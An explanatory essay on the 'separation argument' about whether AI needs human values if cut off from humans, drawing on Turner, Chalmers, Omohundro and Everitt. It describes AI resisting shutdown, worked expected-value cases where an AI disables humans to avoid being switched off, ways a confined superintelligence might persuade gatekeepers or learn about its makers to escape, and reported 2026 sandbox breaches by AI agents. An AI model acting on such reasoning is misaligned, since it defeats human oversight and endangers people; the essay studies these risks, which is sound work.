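# The separation argument: would AI still need human values if it did not share our environment?

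## Value alignment and the environment it assumes

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI's goals fit human values well enough that its actions are good for humans. Most work on the problem assumes that the AI acts where people live and uses things people need. According to the separation argument, advanced AI would not need goals that match ours if it had no contact with humans, as if people lived in one half of a divided world and machines in the other. The argument has no standard text, and its name is a descriptive label for a line of thought drawn from philosophers, alignment researchers and futurists. To judge it, a reader needs to know why researchers worry about an AI's goals and how far that worry depends on where the AI is.

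### What it means for an AI to have goals

In computer science, a goal can be fairly minimal. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) starts from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, a number called the reward defines the goal. The program receives this number from its environment and learns to maximize the total.

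Philosophers dispute whether such a program really has goals. Daniel Dennett argued that we understand complicated systems best by treating them as rational agents with goals and intentions, an approach he called the intentional stance, and he thought AI systems could really have goals. Critics answer that these systems show no sign of having a mind. Gabriel and Ghazavi leave the question open. The alignment problem doesn't depend on the answer, because a program that reliably steers towards some result has the same effects on people whether or not it really has goals.

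Many machines have no goals even in the thin sense. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, gives the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its designers know that the owner wants a clean floor, but the Roomba only runs a procedure that usually produces one. If a kitten has left a mess on the carpet, the Roomba will smear the mess around the living room. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, groups an AI's goals, desires and preferences as its "values". He admits that this may be a sort of anthropomorphism but keeps it as a working assumption.

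### What alignment asks, and why it is hard

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides value alignment into the technical problem of encoding values in a machine so that it reliably acts on them and the normative problem of choosing which values to encode, given that people disagree. Neither problem requires an AI to care about things as a person does. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes artificial moral agents, which would share our values, from systems that merely act in line with values their designers have taught or encoded. An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with what humans value or leave it out.

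Aligning an AI with human values is difficult partly because nobody has a full description of them. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, lists six things that an AI might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed desires, interests or values. Each has a known defect. For example, broad instructions are hard to state precisely, and people's behaviour can reveal preferences for things that harm them. Shen and colleagues consider values the best target so far, but acknowledge that someone must still choose the values and that it is unclear who should.

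Designers therefore give the machine an incomplete stand-in for what they want, such as a score or a simple measurable objective. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the danger in a comment republished by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. If the state of the world has *n* variables and the machine's objective depends on only *k* of them, the machine will often drive the others to extreme values. Changing a variable outside the objective does not in itself lower the machine's score, so whenever changing it raises the score even slightly, the best plan is to keep changing it until some limit stops the process. If one of those neglected variables is clean air or human life, the plan can score very well and be a catastrophe.

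Small versions of this failure are familiar. A vacuum robot rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a game-playing agent that dies on purpose before a level where points are harder to get. He also repeats an extreme case from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine whose only goal is to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computing hardware. A common reply is that a sufficiently clever machine would know what we meant. Turner answers that it could predict our objections accurately and still go ahead, because its objective gives them no weight.

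### "The humans in its environment"

Many statements of the problem specify whose values count by saying where the people are. Shen and colleagues quote Russell as writing in 2014 that a helpful and safe autonomous system "needs to align its values with those of the humans in its environment", so that its actions add to the value those humans obtain. The abstract of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) opens with the same sentence. Conn speaks of the values of the people an AI "interacts with". In a comment that FHI republished, Russell discusses systems "that operate in the human environment".

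The phrase is only limited evidence of what value alignment assumes, because other definitions, including Gabriel's, mention human values but no place. "Environment" can also mean everything within a machine's reach, rather than a particular room or planet. In an essay for the online magazine Edge, Russell used the well-known example of a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paper clips, and which sets about converting all the matter it can reach. Everyone within its reach is in its environment, however far away they live. Still, the wording fits the way researchers model the problem, and the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues makes the shared environment explicit.

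"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Let *s* be the state of the world, *h* the human's action and *r* the robot's action. The next state is *s′* with probability *T*(*s′* | *s*, *h*, *r*). Both players receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *h*, *r*; *θ*), where *θ* stands for what the human values. Only the human knows *θ*, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does. A robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning should learn that coffee is good for that person, without coming to want coffee itself.

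In one example, a robot can make 90 paper clips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paper clip is worth *θ* to the human and each staple 1 − *θ*. If *θ* is 0.1, 90 staples are worth 81 and 90 paper clips only 9, so a robot that has the preference backwards loses most of the value it could have produced.

In this game, the robot's action helps determine the next state of the world and can affect the human's reward directly. The human also observes the action and may respond to it. Without these three connections, the human would end up with the same reward whatever the robot did, so the robot's goal would not matter to the human. Because the action can affect the reward directly, the human may care about what the robot does even when it changes nothing in the human's surroundings.

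*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, observes that most earlier methods for learning from human feedback implicitly place the people giving it outside the AI's environment. According to the survey, manipulation and reward tampering (interfering with whatever produces the reward) occur when the feedback process is in fact part of that environment and the system can influence it. Contact with AI could also affect people more slowly. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) lists the risk that AI will change people's values as one motive for alignment research, and cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor's concern that long interaction with machines could weaken our moral skills.

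### Intelligence, goals and the pursuit of means

Most alignment researchers think that intelligence and goals can vary independently, a claim they call the orthogonality thesis. They therefore reject the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to have good goals by itself. A chess-playing robot, an example that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) used, illustrates the thesis. A faster processor, more memory and a better model of its opponent would each make the robot better at winning, but none would give it a reason to care whether the opponent is tired or upset. In Russell's terms, from the Edge essay, a machine can get better at making decisions without making better decisions. Chalmers traces the thesis to David Hume, who thought that a being could have any values, however rational it was. Immanuel Kant, by contrast, thought that a fully rational being would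 also be fully moral. If he was right, and intelligence goes with rationality, a machine much more intelligent than us might be much more moral too. Chalmers sides mostly with Hume but says that he cannot be certain.

The chess robot also illustrates instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Omohundro argued that without special precautions the robot would resist shutdown, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, although nobody had programmed it to do any of this. A robot can't play chess when it is off, so Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, concluded that a robot with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on. Computing power helps it run its algorithms, and money would pay for chess books and tutors,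 so *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) predicts that it will develop subgoals of getting more of both. Very little of this reasoning depends on chess, since a robot with the goal of making staples would also need to be running and could also use money and electricity.

Turner gave the idea a mathematical form. He studied Markov decision processes, in which an agent's actions move it between states and earn it rewards. He proved that, in a range of these environments, most reward functions have a best strategy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. Shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leaves many within reach, so more of the possible reward functions favour an outcome that requires staying on. A later chapter extends the result to decision procedures that are not optimal. The theorems hold only in environments with the right structure, and because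 they are about possible reward functions, they cannot be used to predict which ones training will produce.

An objection to Omohundro also rests on that dependence on the environment. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined. The program searches over positions and moves, and more computing power would not add guarding its own plug to that search. This seems right for an ordinary chess program. But Omohundro's robot can plan about books, tutors and off switches as well as chess moves, and the paper itself anticipates the reply that designers could extend a search space. How far instrumental convergence applies to a given AI therefore depends on how much of the world its plans cover, and the plans of an AI that is useful for general tasks would need to cover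 a good deal.

### Two kinds of constraint and two dangers

Chalmers sorts the possible measures for making an advanced AI safe into internal and external constraints. Internal constraints concern the structure of the AI itself. Designers might leave out certain capacities, for example by building a system that answers questions and has no goals of its own, or they might shape its values, as value alignment does. Chalmers expects leaving out capacities to be unstable in the long run, because someone will eventually build AIs with capacities like ours, so he focuses mostly on values. External constraints concern the relation between the AI and us, and include confinement and separation.

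The demands on an AI's values are high. Chalmers is mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task, and he argues that such a system could be disastrous without being hostile. If it values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, he writes, we cannot expect humans to survive in the long run. Even shared values may not be enough, because an AI that valued the same things as we do could compete with us for them. For this reason, he says designers would need to consider carefully whether it should value those things directly or value the fulfilment of human wishes.

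When he turns to external constraints he explains where the harm would come from. If an AI has a body and acts in the same physical environment as humans, he sees at least two worries:

- Humans and the AI may compete for common physical resources, such as space and energy.
- The AI will be able to act physically upon us, and so may do us harm.

Competition for resources and physical harm can occur separately. A company of chess robots could buy so much electricity that a town went short, without any robot touching a person. A single robot with modest needs could injure a technician who tried to switch it off. Limits on an AI's consumption would help only with the first problem, and limits on its strength only with the second.

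Chalmers's "at least" matters because he is writing here about AIs with bodies. An AI could manipulate people, or have the slower influence that worries Vallor, without a body. For the separation argument, the second danger therefore has to include every way an AI might affect people, through words as well as force. Chalmers does not rely on the external side alone, since he introduces protective measures as a way to check, at least in the early stages, that an AI is as benign as its designers intended. But he says it makes sense to explore any alternatives to sharing a physical environment, and he first suggests creating AI inside virtual worlds.

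So far, the reasons for wanting an AI to have human values have depended on these two dangers. The neutral superintelligence is a threat because it would have uses for the resources we live on, and the chess robot is a threat because it could stop us from turning it off. If an AI had equally alien goals but used nothing that humans need, now or later, and had no way to affect them, what would be left of the alignment problem?

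## The separation argument, premise by premise

The separation argument has five premises:

1. A misaligned AI harms humans only through contact with them.
2. Humans can cut the contact.
3. Cutting it costs less than aligning the AI.
4. The cut lasts even though the AI does not share our values.
5. What happens on the AI's side does not matter to us.

If all five are true, value alignment is unnecessary.

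The conclusion needs each premise for a different reason. Premises 1, 2 and 4 would together keep people safe, because an AI could harm them only through contact, which they would have permanently prevented. Premise 3 is needed because people would have little reason to choose separation if alignment took fewer resources. Premise 5 is needed because someone might be safe from an AI and still object to what it did with its half of the universe.

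Whether humans can cut contact, what they would have to give up to do so, and how long they could stay separated are questions about engineering, economics and physics. Premises 1 and 5 are more philosophical, and a thought experiment is enough to test them, because we can assume a separation that is perfect and permanent and requires no sacrifice.

### What counts as contact

Distance is the most obvious kind of separation, but a distant AI could still affect people. An AI on the Moon could send radio messages to Earth, and one that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would darken the Earth without coming near it. An AI could also be separate in resources without being distant. It might run in the middle of a city on a power source that nobody else wanted, taking nothing from the residents while talking to them all day. A third kind is separation in information. A computer with no network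 connection and no screen gives people no information, though it may draw electricity from their grid and heat their building.

Causal separation is the strictest kind because nothing on either side affects the other, which rules out both messages and shared resources. Ordinary distance doesn't achieve it. An event's future light cone is the region that a signal from it could reach without travelling faster than light, and only what lies outside that region is out of the event's reach.

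Full separation means that people and AIs cannot causally affect each other. Anything weaker is partial separation, including a legal ban on AIs owning farmland. A link may also run in only one direction, and that direction is easy to mistake. If people watch an AI through a one-way mirror, the AI can influence them, because what they see can change what they do, but they cannot influence the AI.

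The argument fails if "contact" changes its meaning between premises. If it means being close enough to touch, premise 1 is false, because a distant AI could deceive people by radio or block their sunlight. If it means any causal influence, premise 1 is hard to deny, since harming people is a way of affecting them, but premise 2 becomes very demanding, because moving the AI elsewhere no longer satisfies it.

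Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, makes a related proposal to separate people from each other by giving each person a simulated world that an AI adjusts to that person's values. This would avoid merging everyone's values into a single set, which he regards as the hardest part of value alignment and probably impossible without sacrificing someone's interests. But he assumes that the AI is well aligned and that researchers have found a way to learn each person's values accurately. A superintelligence would also have to run the simulations and divide physical resources between them. People would be separated from each other but would rely completely on the AI, so their safety would depend on its values.

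### Turner's divided universe

The cleanest case of full separation comes from Turner's online post *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes*. A human designer gives an AI a utility function, a rule that scores every possible history of the universe, with higher scores for histories the AI should prefer. From then on, the AI is in the right half of the universe and the designer is in the left. Nothing crosses between them, and neither side learns what happened in the other half until the end of time. When a commenter asked whether this meant sending the AI outside our light cone, Turner agreed that the transfer was magic and said he was not claiming it was possible in our universe.

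He also assumes that utility is additive across the halves. If *h* is the history of the whole universe, then

*u*(*h*) = *u*_left(*h*_left) + *u*_right(*h*_right).

Now suppose that the AI follows causal decision theory, which rates each action by the results it would cause. The expected utility of an action *a* is the expected value of the left half plus the expected value of the right half if the AI does *a*. Nothing the AI does changes the left half, so its expected value is the same number for every action. Call that number *c*:

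*EU*(*a*) = *c* + *E*[*u*_right(*h*_right) | *a*].

When the AI compares two actions, *c* appears on both sides and cancels out. The human half is a constant in its calculation.

Suppose that building things in its own half is worth 100 to the AI, and that it values our half at *c*. Acting against humans as well would reduce the total by 5, for the resources used on weapons, say, and would gain nothing because no weapon could cross the line. The AI compares *c* + 100 with *c* + 95 and leaves humans alone. The difference is 5 whether *c* is 40 or, because the AI loathes everything about our half, minus a million. Premise 1 therefore doesn't require an indifferent AI, because under full separation even a hostile one would gain nothing by acting against humans.

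The lack of a causal link between the two halves protects the humans. Additivity only lets the AI ignore the human half when making decisions about its own. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which concerns agents in universes that cannot influence each other, Treutlein (2023) points out that a total utilitarian, who adds up well-being everywhere, has additive utility, but an average utilitarian doesn't. An average utilitarian deciding whether to create a person with a fairly good life would have to consider whether lives in the other universe are better or worse. Treutlein finds that in an ordinary equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own action, agents with additive utilities pursue their own values in their own universe and ignore one another.

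Turner concludes that the danger from power-seeking is not intrinsic to the alignment problem, because it also depends on the structure of the AI's environment. One commenter objected that this did not correct the instrumental convergence thesis, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose version Turner had cited, never said that other people had to be present. An AI alone in its half would still have reason to seek survival and resources. Turner accepted this, and replied that he was criticizing a quicker inference he sometimes met, that if a smart AI exists and there are humans somewhere in the universe, the AI will find a way to hurt them. The commenter's point still matters for the separation argument, because the AI in the right half is as acquisitive as any other. People are safe from it only because it cannot acquire them or their possessions.

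### Adding a switch

The AI's best choice changes if even one causal link connects its environment to ours. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humans will switch the AI off before it has built anything, and that it can now prevent this by disabling them first, which would still reduce the value it gets by 5. If it ignores the humans, it has a 90% chance of getting 100, for an expected value of 90. If it disables them, it is certain to get 100 minus 5, or 95. The AI that left humans alone now acts against them, although its goal has not changed.

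| Chance that humans switch the AI off | Value of ignoring them | Value of disabling them | Better choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 95 | Ignore |
| 3% | 97 | 95 | Ignore |
| 5% | 95 | 95 | Either |
| 10% | 90 | 95 | Disable |

In general, if the AI's project is worth *V*, disabling the humans reduces that value by *k*, and the chance of a switch-off is *p*, then ignoring the humans is worth (1 − *p*)*V* and disabling them is worth *V* − *k*. Disabling them is better whenever *pV* is greater than *k*. The more the project is worth, the smaller the chance of a switch-off needed to make disabling them better. If *V* were 10,000 and *k* were still 5, any chance above 0.05% would be enough. Turner proves a similar result in his thesis. For a wide range of decision procedures, the share of possible settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

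The numbers also depend on whether the attack would work. If an attempt to disable the humans had only a 50% chance of success, the risk of a switch-off would fall from 10% to 5%, and the attempt would be worth 95 − 5 = 90, no better than ignoring them. Defences can thus partly replace distance by ensuring that an attack requires more resources or is less likely to succeed. But they would have to hold against an AI assumed to be far more capable than the people who built them.

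### Following the causal paths

Everitt and his co-authors worked out a general way to find such motives. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a decision problem as a diagram in which one node is the AI's decision, another is its utility and the rest are other features of the world. Arrows show what causally influences what. An AI has an instrumental control incentive over some feature *X* if its influence on *X*, taken separately from everything else its decision does, makes a difference to its utility. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if a causal path runs through *X*:

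decision → *X* → utility,

where each arrow may stand for a chain of several.

One of their examples is a program that recommends posts and gets utility from clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on, so the program has an incentive to change those opinions, perhaps by showing posts that make people angry and predictable. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward.

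An agent has an incentive to control something only if its decision can affect that thing and that thing affects its goal. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants her students to do well in a test. Her decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so she has an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects the results, and she would cure every student if she could, but her decision can't make anyone healthier. Similarly, a chess program would benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation but has no way to bring it about.

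In the divided universe, no arrow leads from the AI's decision to the humans. The switch creates a path from the AI's decision to the humans' ability to turn it off, then to whether the AI keeps running, and then to its utility. People could break this path in two places, either by protecting the switch so that the AI cannot interfere with it or with them, or by giving up the switch.

Protecting the switch leaves the AI in the position of the lecturer with sick students. It would be better off with the humans out of the way but cannot remove them, so they are safe only while that remains true. Giving up the switch takes away this motive, but the AI can still harm the humans by accident if it can affect them.

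Everitt and colleagues say that their test ignores side effects, including the damage Russell described to things that a machine's objective leaves out. If the two halves are linked again and the humans have no switch, the AI might have to choose between a clean factory worth 100 to it and a factory worth 101 whose fumes poison the humans. It builds the second factory. It has no incentive to poison anyone, because the factory would be worth just as much to it if the fumes blew away from the humans.

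Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) therefore add a condition in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Removing an AI's incentive to control something makes that thing safe only if it is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable thing to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily under the right pressure in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that a person's political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically when influences pull them in many directions. Human life seems less stable. It depends on a narrow range of temperatures and on clean air and water, and large industrial projects can disturb all of these without anyone intending it.

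Premise 1 therefore protects people only if separation keeps them from mattering to the AI's goal and also keeps the AI's actions from affecting them in any way. Blocking all effects of its actions on people achieves both, but making the AI indifferent to them achieves only the first.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. It doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. If the chance of a switch-off is 3%, the path exists and the AI would be better off without the switch, but it would lose more than it gained by removing it. More seriously for the separation argument, someone has to know the causal relationships before drawing the diagram, and such diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. An AI that can build a radio can create a causal link that wasn't in the diagram, which is one reason to doubt that a barrier would last.

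### Threats without contact

Turner mentions a possible exception to his conclusion, an AI that uses evidential decision theory. The expected value of the human half is constant only for an AI that rates actions by what they cause. Evidential decision theory instead rates an action by how good the world is likely to be given that the agent takes it. If the AI's choice is evidence about what humans are doing in their half, the expected value of that half can vary with the choice, even though the AI causes nothing there.

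Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that if we take into account the values of distant civilizations we can never contact, it becomes more likely that they do the same for us. He starts from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who cannot communicate each reply to a letter with C or D. A reply of C gives each of the others $2, while D gives the sender $5. Whatever the others do, D leaves the sender $5 better off, and if everyone reasons this way, everyone gets $5. But if the players know that they all think alike, each can expect the other nineteen to send C if they do, which pays each player $38. Treutlein finds the same contrast in his model of disconnected universes. Agents who would otherwise ignore each other can cooperate under an equilibrium concept that lets each treat its own choice as evidence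 about the others.

The same reasoning might support threats. An AI could commit to using its own half for whatever humans would hate most unless they arranged their half to suit it. If the humans predicted this commitment, they might give in, and the AI might make the commitment because it predicted that they would. Turner raises this possibility but says it is beside his point. Treutlein thinks coercion should be irrelevant to this sort of cooperation because nobody actually makes a threat, but he adds that threats might matter for the same reason that bargaining does. There is also a friendly version, called acausal trade. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, another online post, describes a bargain between possible worlds in which humans solve alignment and worlds in which an AI takes over. The humans' side of the bargain would be to give planets to a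 simulated AI that wants paper clips.

Oesterheld's argument relies on a vast universe that contains many agents who think much as we do. Turner's universe instead contains one humanity and one AI with a very different design, so the choices of one may be poor evidence about the choices of the other. A threat also has to involve something its target cares about. Oesterheld notes that we cannot benefit agents who do not care about our part of the universe, and by the same logic an AI could not threaten humans who do not care about its part. If premise 5 is true, the AI has nothing to threaten us with, so the exception to premise 1 is a serious problem only for people who already reject premise 5.

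### Whether the AI's half matters

Turner does reject it. He doesn't conclude from the divided universe that alignment is unnecessary, because the designer still wants the AI to do good things with the right half. His post lists three difficulties that separation leaves untouched:

- An incomplete stand-in for what the designer wants still gives poor results, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.
- Human values are still complex, so it is still hard to get an AI to fill its half with human flourishing.
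- If the AI learns by training in its own half, it may still end up with a goal other than the one that the training was supposed to produce, which researchers call an inner alignment problem.

The additive formula also applies when the designer chooses which utility function *f* to give the AI. Since the AI cannot affect the left half, which is ours, that half is worth the same to the designer whatever *f* is. The expected value of each choice is therefore a constant plus the value of the right half given *f*. The designer can ignore our half when choosing the AI's goals because the choice affects only the right half, and the AI can ignore our half for the same reason.

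Suppose human life in the left half is worth 100 to the designer, and a flourishing right half would be worth another 100. If the halves were connected and a misaligned AI destroyed everything of value, the designer would lose 200. In the divided universe, the same AI wastes only the right half, so the loss is 100. If the designer gives the right half a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the loss is 100*w*. Premise 5 amounts to the claim that *w* is zero.

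A commenter pressed this point against Turner, arguing that the utility function already contained the stakes and that dividing the universe lowered them only for someone who cared little about the far half. The commenter thought the whole post could have been replaced by the remark that an AI that cannot affect your utility is low stakes. Turner replied that the stakes were lower in a straightforward way, because an unaligned AI in the right half could not kill you and your civilization. Both are partly right, since with *w* at 1 the designer still has 100 at stake, as much as all of life at home is worth, but the division has removed the other 100 without changing what the designer values.

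They also disagreed about whether anyone can care about a place they will never see. The commenter preferred to treat utility as a judgement about the world as one perceives or expects it. Turner answered that a designer with beliefs about how the right half began and how it would develop could work out its expected utility without observing it. He compared this to preferring to start a universe that fills with flourishing over one that fills with suffering, even if one would see neither. The commenter's own remarks support Turner, since they noted that most of our light cone also goes unobserved and that mistakes in an inaccessible region should count as much as mistakes in those unobserved parts. If a famine on an unvisited island is bad, the AI's half cannot be unimportant just because nobody sees it.

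Premise 5 is easiest to accept if the far half would merely be empty. Turner thinks that most mistakes in specifying the AI's goals would have roughly this result. The AI might, for example, stimulate its own reward signal forever, which researchers call wireheading. He says its designers would have to be quite good at alignment before it had any motive to create humans and harm them. If so, a goal that involves people but gets their welfare slightly wrong could be worse than one that has nothing to do with people, because it might fill the far half with people living badly instead of leaving it worthless.

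The post says that the AI will not create any humans, but Turner wrote in the comments that it could still hurt us "in a sense" by using its computers to simulate humans and torture them. Some decision theories do seem to lead to that. The victims would not be the people in the left half, but someone who thinks that a suffering person matters wherever the suffering happens will still count it as a loss, perhaps an enormous one. Accepting premise 5 in full means being indifferent between a far half that flourishes, one that is empty and one full of misery, which is a much stronger position than caring more about one's own half. The premise also leaves out any interests that the AI itself might have, which belong among the drawbacks of separation.

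### Writing values down only once

Full separation also makes alignment harder, which is a problem for anyone who does care about the far half. As another commenter put it, the designer has to write human values in code, send them across in a single transfer and hope the code does everything perfectly. Nothing can come back, because anything that did would be a way for the AI to affect humans. This rules out many of the more promising approaches to alignment, in which people watch what an AI does and give it feedback. For instance, the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model would have nobody to learn from.

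Turner's thesis describes specifying an AI's goal as a repeated game in which designers supply a reward function, the AI acts on it, and the designers correct the function when they see the result. Under separation, they can supply the function once but can't correct it afterward. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of the research, also describes alignment as iterative. It holds that interaction between humans and machines is key to achieving alignment, and warns that a system that is aligned now will not stay aligned forever. According to *Position Paper* (2025), an essay on what to expect from general-purpose AI, whatever values an agent starts with could change as it learns from a complex environment. Even a perfect first specification might therefore not be enough.

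The designers could keep a channel open for feedback, but the separation would then be incomplete. A causal path would run from the AI's decision through the humans' reports to its future reward, so by the test of Everitt and colleagues it could have an incentive to control those reports, including by interfering with the people who correct it.

One participant in the discussion suggested testing a separated AI by giving it a small, nearly worthless region, such as the Moon or an asteroid, and releasing the same design on Earth if all went well. The participant acknowledged that the AI might behave well only until its release. Another doubted that good conduct in an empty place would be much evidence about conduct on Earth, where almost everything that people value would be within the AI's reach. A trial also needs someone to see the result, and nobody does in the fully divided universe.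 Turner offered his universe as an extreme example of how a common inference can fail, and said that he was not recommending it as a good setting in which to think about alignment.

### Moot or lower stakes

The word "unnecessary" in the conclusion could mean that nothing depends on the AI's values, so that alignment is moot, or that less depends on them than before. The difference is easier to see with both sources of loss in one expression. Let *q* be the chance that a misaligned AI gets through the separation and destroys everything of value on the human side, which is worth *L*. Let *R* be the difference in value between an aligned and a misaligned AI's half, and *w* the weight that people give to it. The expected loss from misalignment is then

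*qL* + *wR*.

In a shared environment *q* may be close to 1, and in Turner's universe it is zero. If *L* and *R* are both 100 and people care about the far half a tenth as much as their own, separation that cuts *q* from 1 to 0.01 reduces the loss from 110 to 11. That would be an excellent reason to build a barrier, but ten of the remaining eleven points would be on the far side, where only better values in the AI could recover them.

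Alignment stops mattering only if *q* and *w* are both zero. A small *w* is not enough, because *R* may be very large. Turner's two halves are presumably the same size, but if people kept one planet and gave an AI the rest of the galaxy, even slight concern for what happened there could outweigh everything that happened on the planet.

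## Keeping AI in a simulated world or sandbox

Premise 2 of the separation argument is that humans can cut contact with an AI. They might try to do this by leaving it on a computer in an ordinary building and controlling what information passes in and out. Programmers already use sandboxes, restricted computing environments meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside them. Chalmers considers a much more ambitious version, in which the AI's whole world is a simulation.

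### The leakproof singularity

Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean an explosion of intelligence in which each generation of AI designs a more intelligent successor. In a leakproof singularity, this would happen inside a virtual world from which nothing could get out. The AI could act freely there but could not act directly on us. Its designers would watch how it behaved in many simulated settings before deciding whether to give it access to our world. They would also write the simulation's laws so that no action inside it could open an exit.

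Observing a simulation lets information out of it, and that information can change what the observers do. The same people presumably control whether the AI gets out, since many of the benefits they hope for depend on eventually giving it an internet connection or a body. The AI therefore only needs to influence a human decision to get out, even if it finds no flaw in the laws of its world. Chalmers thinks that a superintelligence in communication with people would get out if it wanted to.

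To influence people's decisions reliably, the AI would have to know something about them, so the designers must also prevent information from leaking in. That rules out conversation and access to human texts. A superintelligence could learn much of our psychology from texts and then behave, under observation, in whatever way would lead people to release it. Even without either source, it could learn about its makers from the world they made, as an archaeologist can estimate the size of a hand from the handle of a tool. The world's inhabitants might look for evidence of their creators' weaknesses, in what Chalmers jokingly calls an "unintelligent design" movement. Designers could try to remove such clues, but a superintelligence might find some they had missed, or make plans based on the mere possibility that it had designers. Chalmers concludes that the leakproof singularity is "an unattainable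 ideal" and that confining a superintelligence to a virtual world is almost certainly impossible.

Most of this argument is hard to dispute, but the claim that a superintelligence would succeed is a judgement about how far people can be influenced, and there is only a little evidence about that. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) recounts five experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked by text to people playing its gatekeepers. In three of them, the gatekeeper let him out. We can't infer from five role-playing games how often real guards would give in, but these gatekeepers were facing another human, not a superintelligence.

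The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that we probably live in a simulation ourselves, and that our creators are likely to destroy us before we become intelligent enough to threaten them. In a 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers answered that most simulations probably run unobserved, with their creators gathering statistics at the end, and that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that someone observes. People could likewise reduce the risk from a simulated AI by observing it less. If they read only a yes or no at the end of each run, the AI could influence them only through that one bit of information, but they would also have only that bit to judge whether it was safe.

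### Using the simulation as a test

Chalmers still recommends virtual worlds for early systems. If designers avoid red pills and communication, he thinks they can reasonably expect to watch such systems, at least initially, without giving them control over our world. The method is not foolproof, but he considers it almost certainly safer than building AI with a physical body.

Keeping AI in a simulated world would have technical drawbacks. The AI could run only as fast as the computer simulating its world, and simulating a whole physical world in detail would take enormous processing power. Designers could save effort by giving the world a simple physics and running the AI's thinking as a separate process. The inhabitants would then find no brains in their bodies, and Chalmers expects they would come to believe, like Descartes, that mind and body are different things. They would also find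 it harder to enhance their own thinking unless the designers gave them special access to it.

Chalmers thinks these limits might be welcome because they would let people study early systems without worrying about an intelligence explosion. If the designers disliked what they saw, they could leave the AI in isolation or slow the simulation down while they worked on other systems. (He thinks switching the simulation off might be a form of genocide if the AIs were conscious.) If they liked what they saw, they could remove the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later connecting the AI to bodies and giving it access to its own code.

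In this plan the simulation tests whether the AI has good values, so it supplements value alignment instead of replacing it. Yampolskiy, who also analysed the leakproof singularity, came closer to the separation argument. He held that people should never release a confined AI, even if they have reason to believe it is benign. Chalmers was not sure that he agreed, because someone will probably build an unconfined AI eventually and it would be better if the first one were benign. Any proposal to seal AI away has this weakness, since even a perfect barrier around one system does not stop someone else from building another without one. The premise that humans can cut contact therefore has to be true of everyone able to build a dangerous AI.

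### Sandboxes around systems that already know us

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, fail the condition that nothing leaks in before anyone tries to confine them. Their developers train them on enormous quantities of human writing, the kind of material Chalmers would have kept from a simulated AI. A sandbox can limit what such a model does, but it can't remove what the model has already learned about people and their computers. A developer could in principle raise an AI in a simulated world without any human text, but that AI wouldn't be able to read English.

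AI systems have also gotten out of sandboxes. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests. Errors in setting up a test show how people run sandboxes, and a carefully built one might still hold. But the separation argument depends as much on how people run sandboxes as on how they design them, and these systems were far less capable than the superintelligence Chalmers had in mind.

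### Could a sealed mind become superintelligent?

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, another of the commentators, doubted that a mind cut off from the world could become superintelligent, whereas Chalmers feared that a simulation could not contain a superintelligence. Heylighen argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and dealing with surroundings that respond to one's actions. He also thought that values need a rich environment, and that without values an AI would stop improving.

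Chalmers answered that if bodies and culture are crucial to intelligence, designers could give the AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate its physical and cultural environment along with its brain. This would take more resources than simulating a brain alone. In a rough timetable for emulating human intelligence, he allowed an extra century for embodiment and interaction with an environment.

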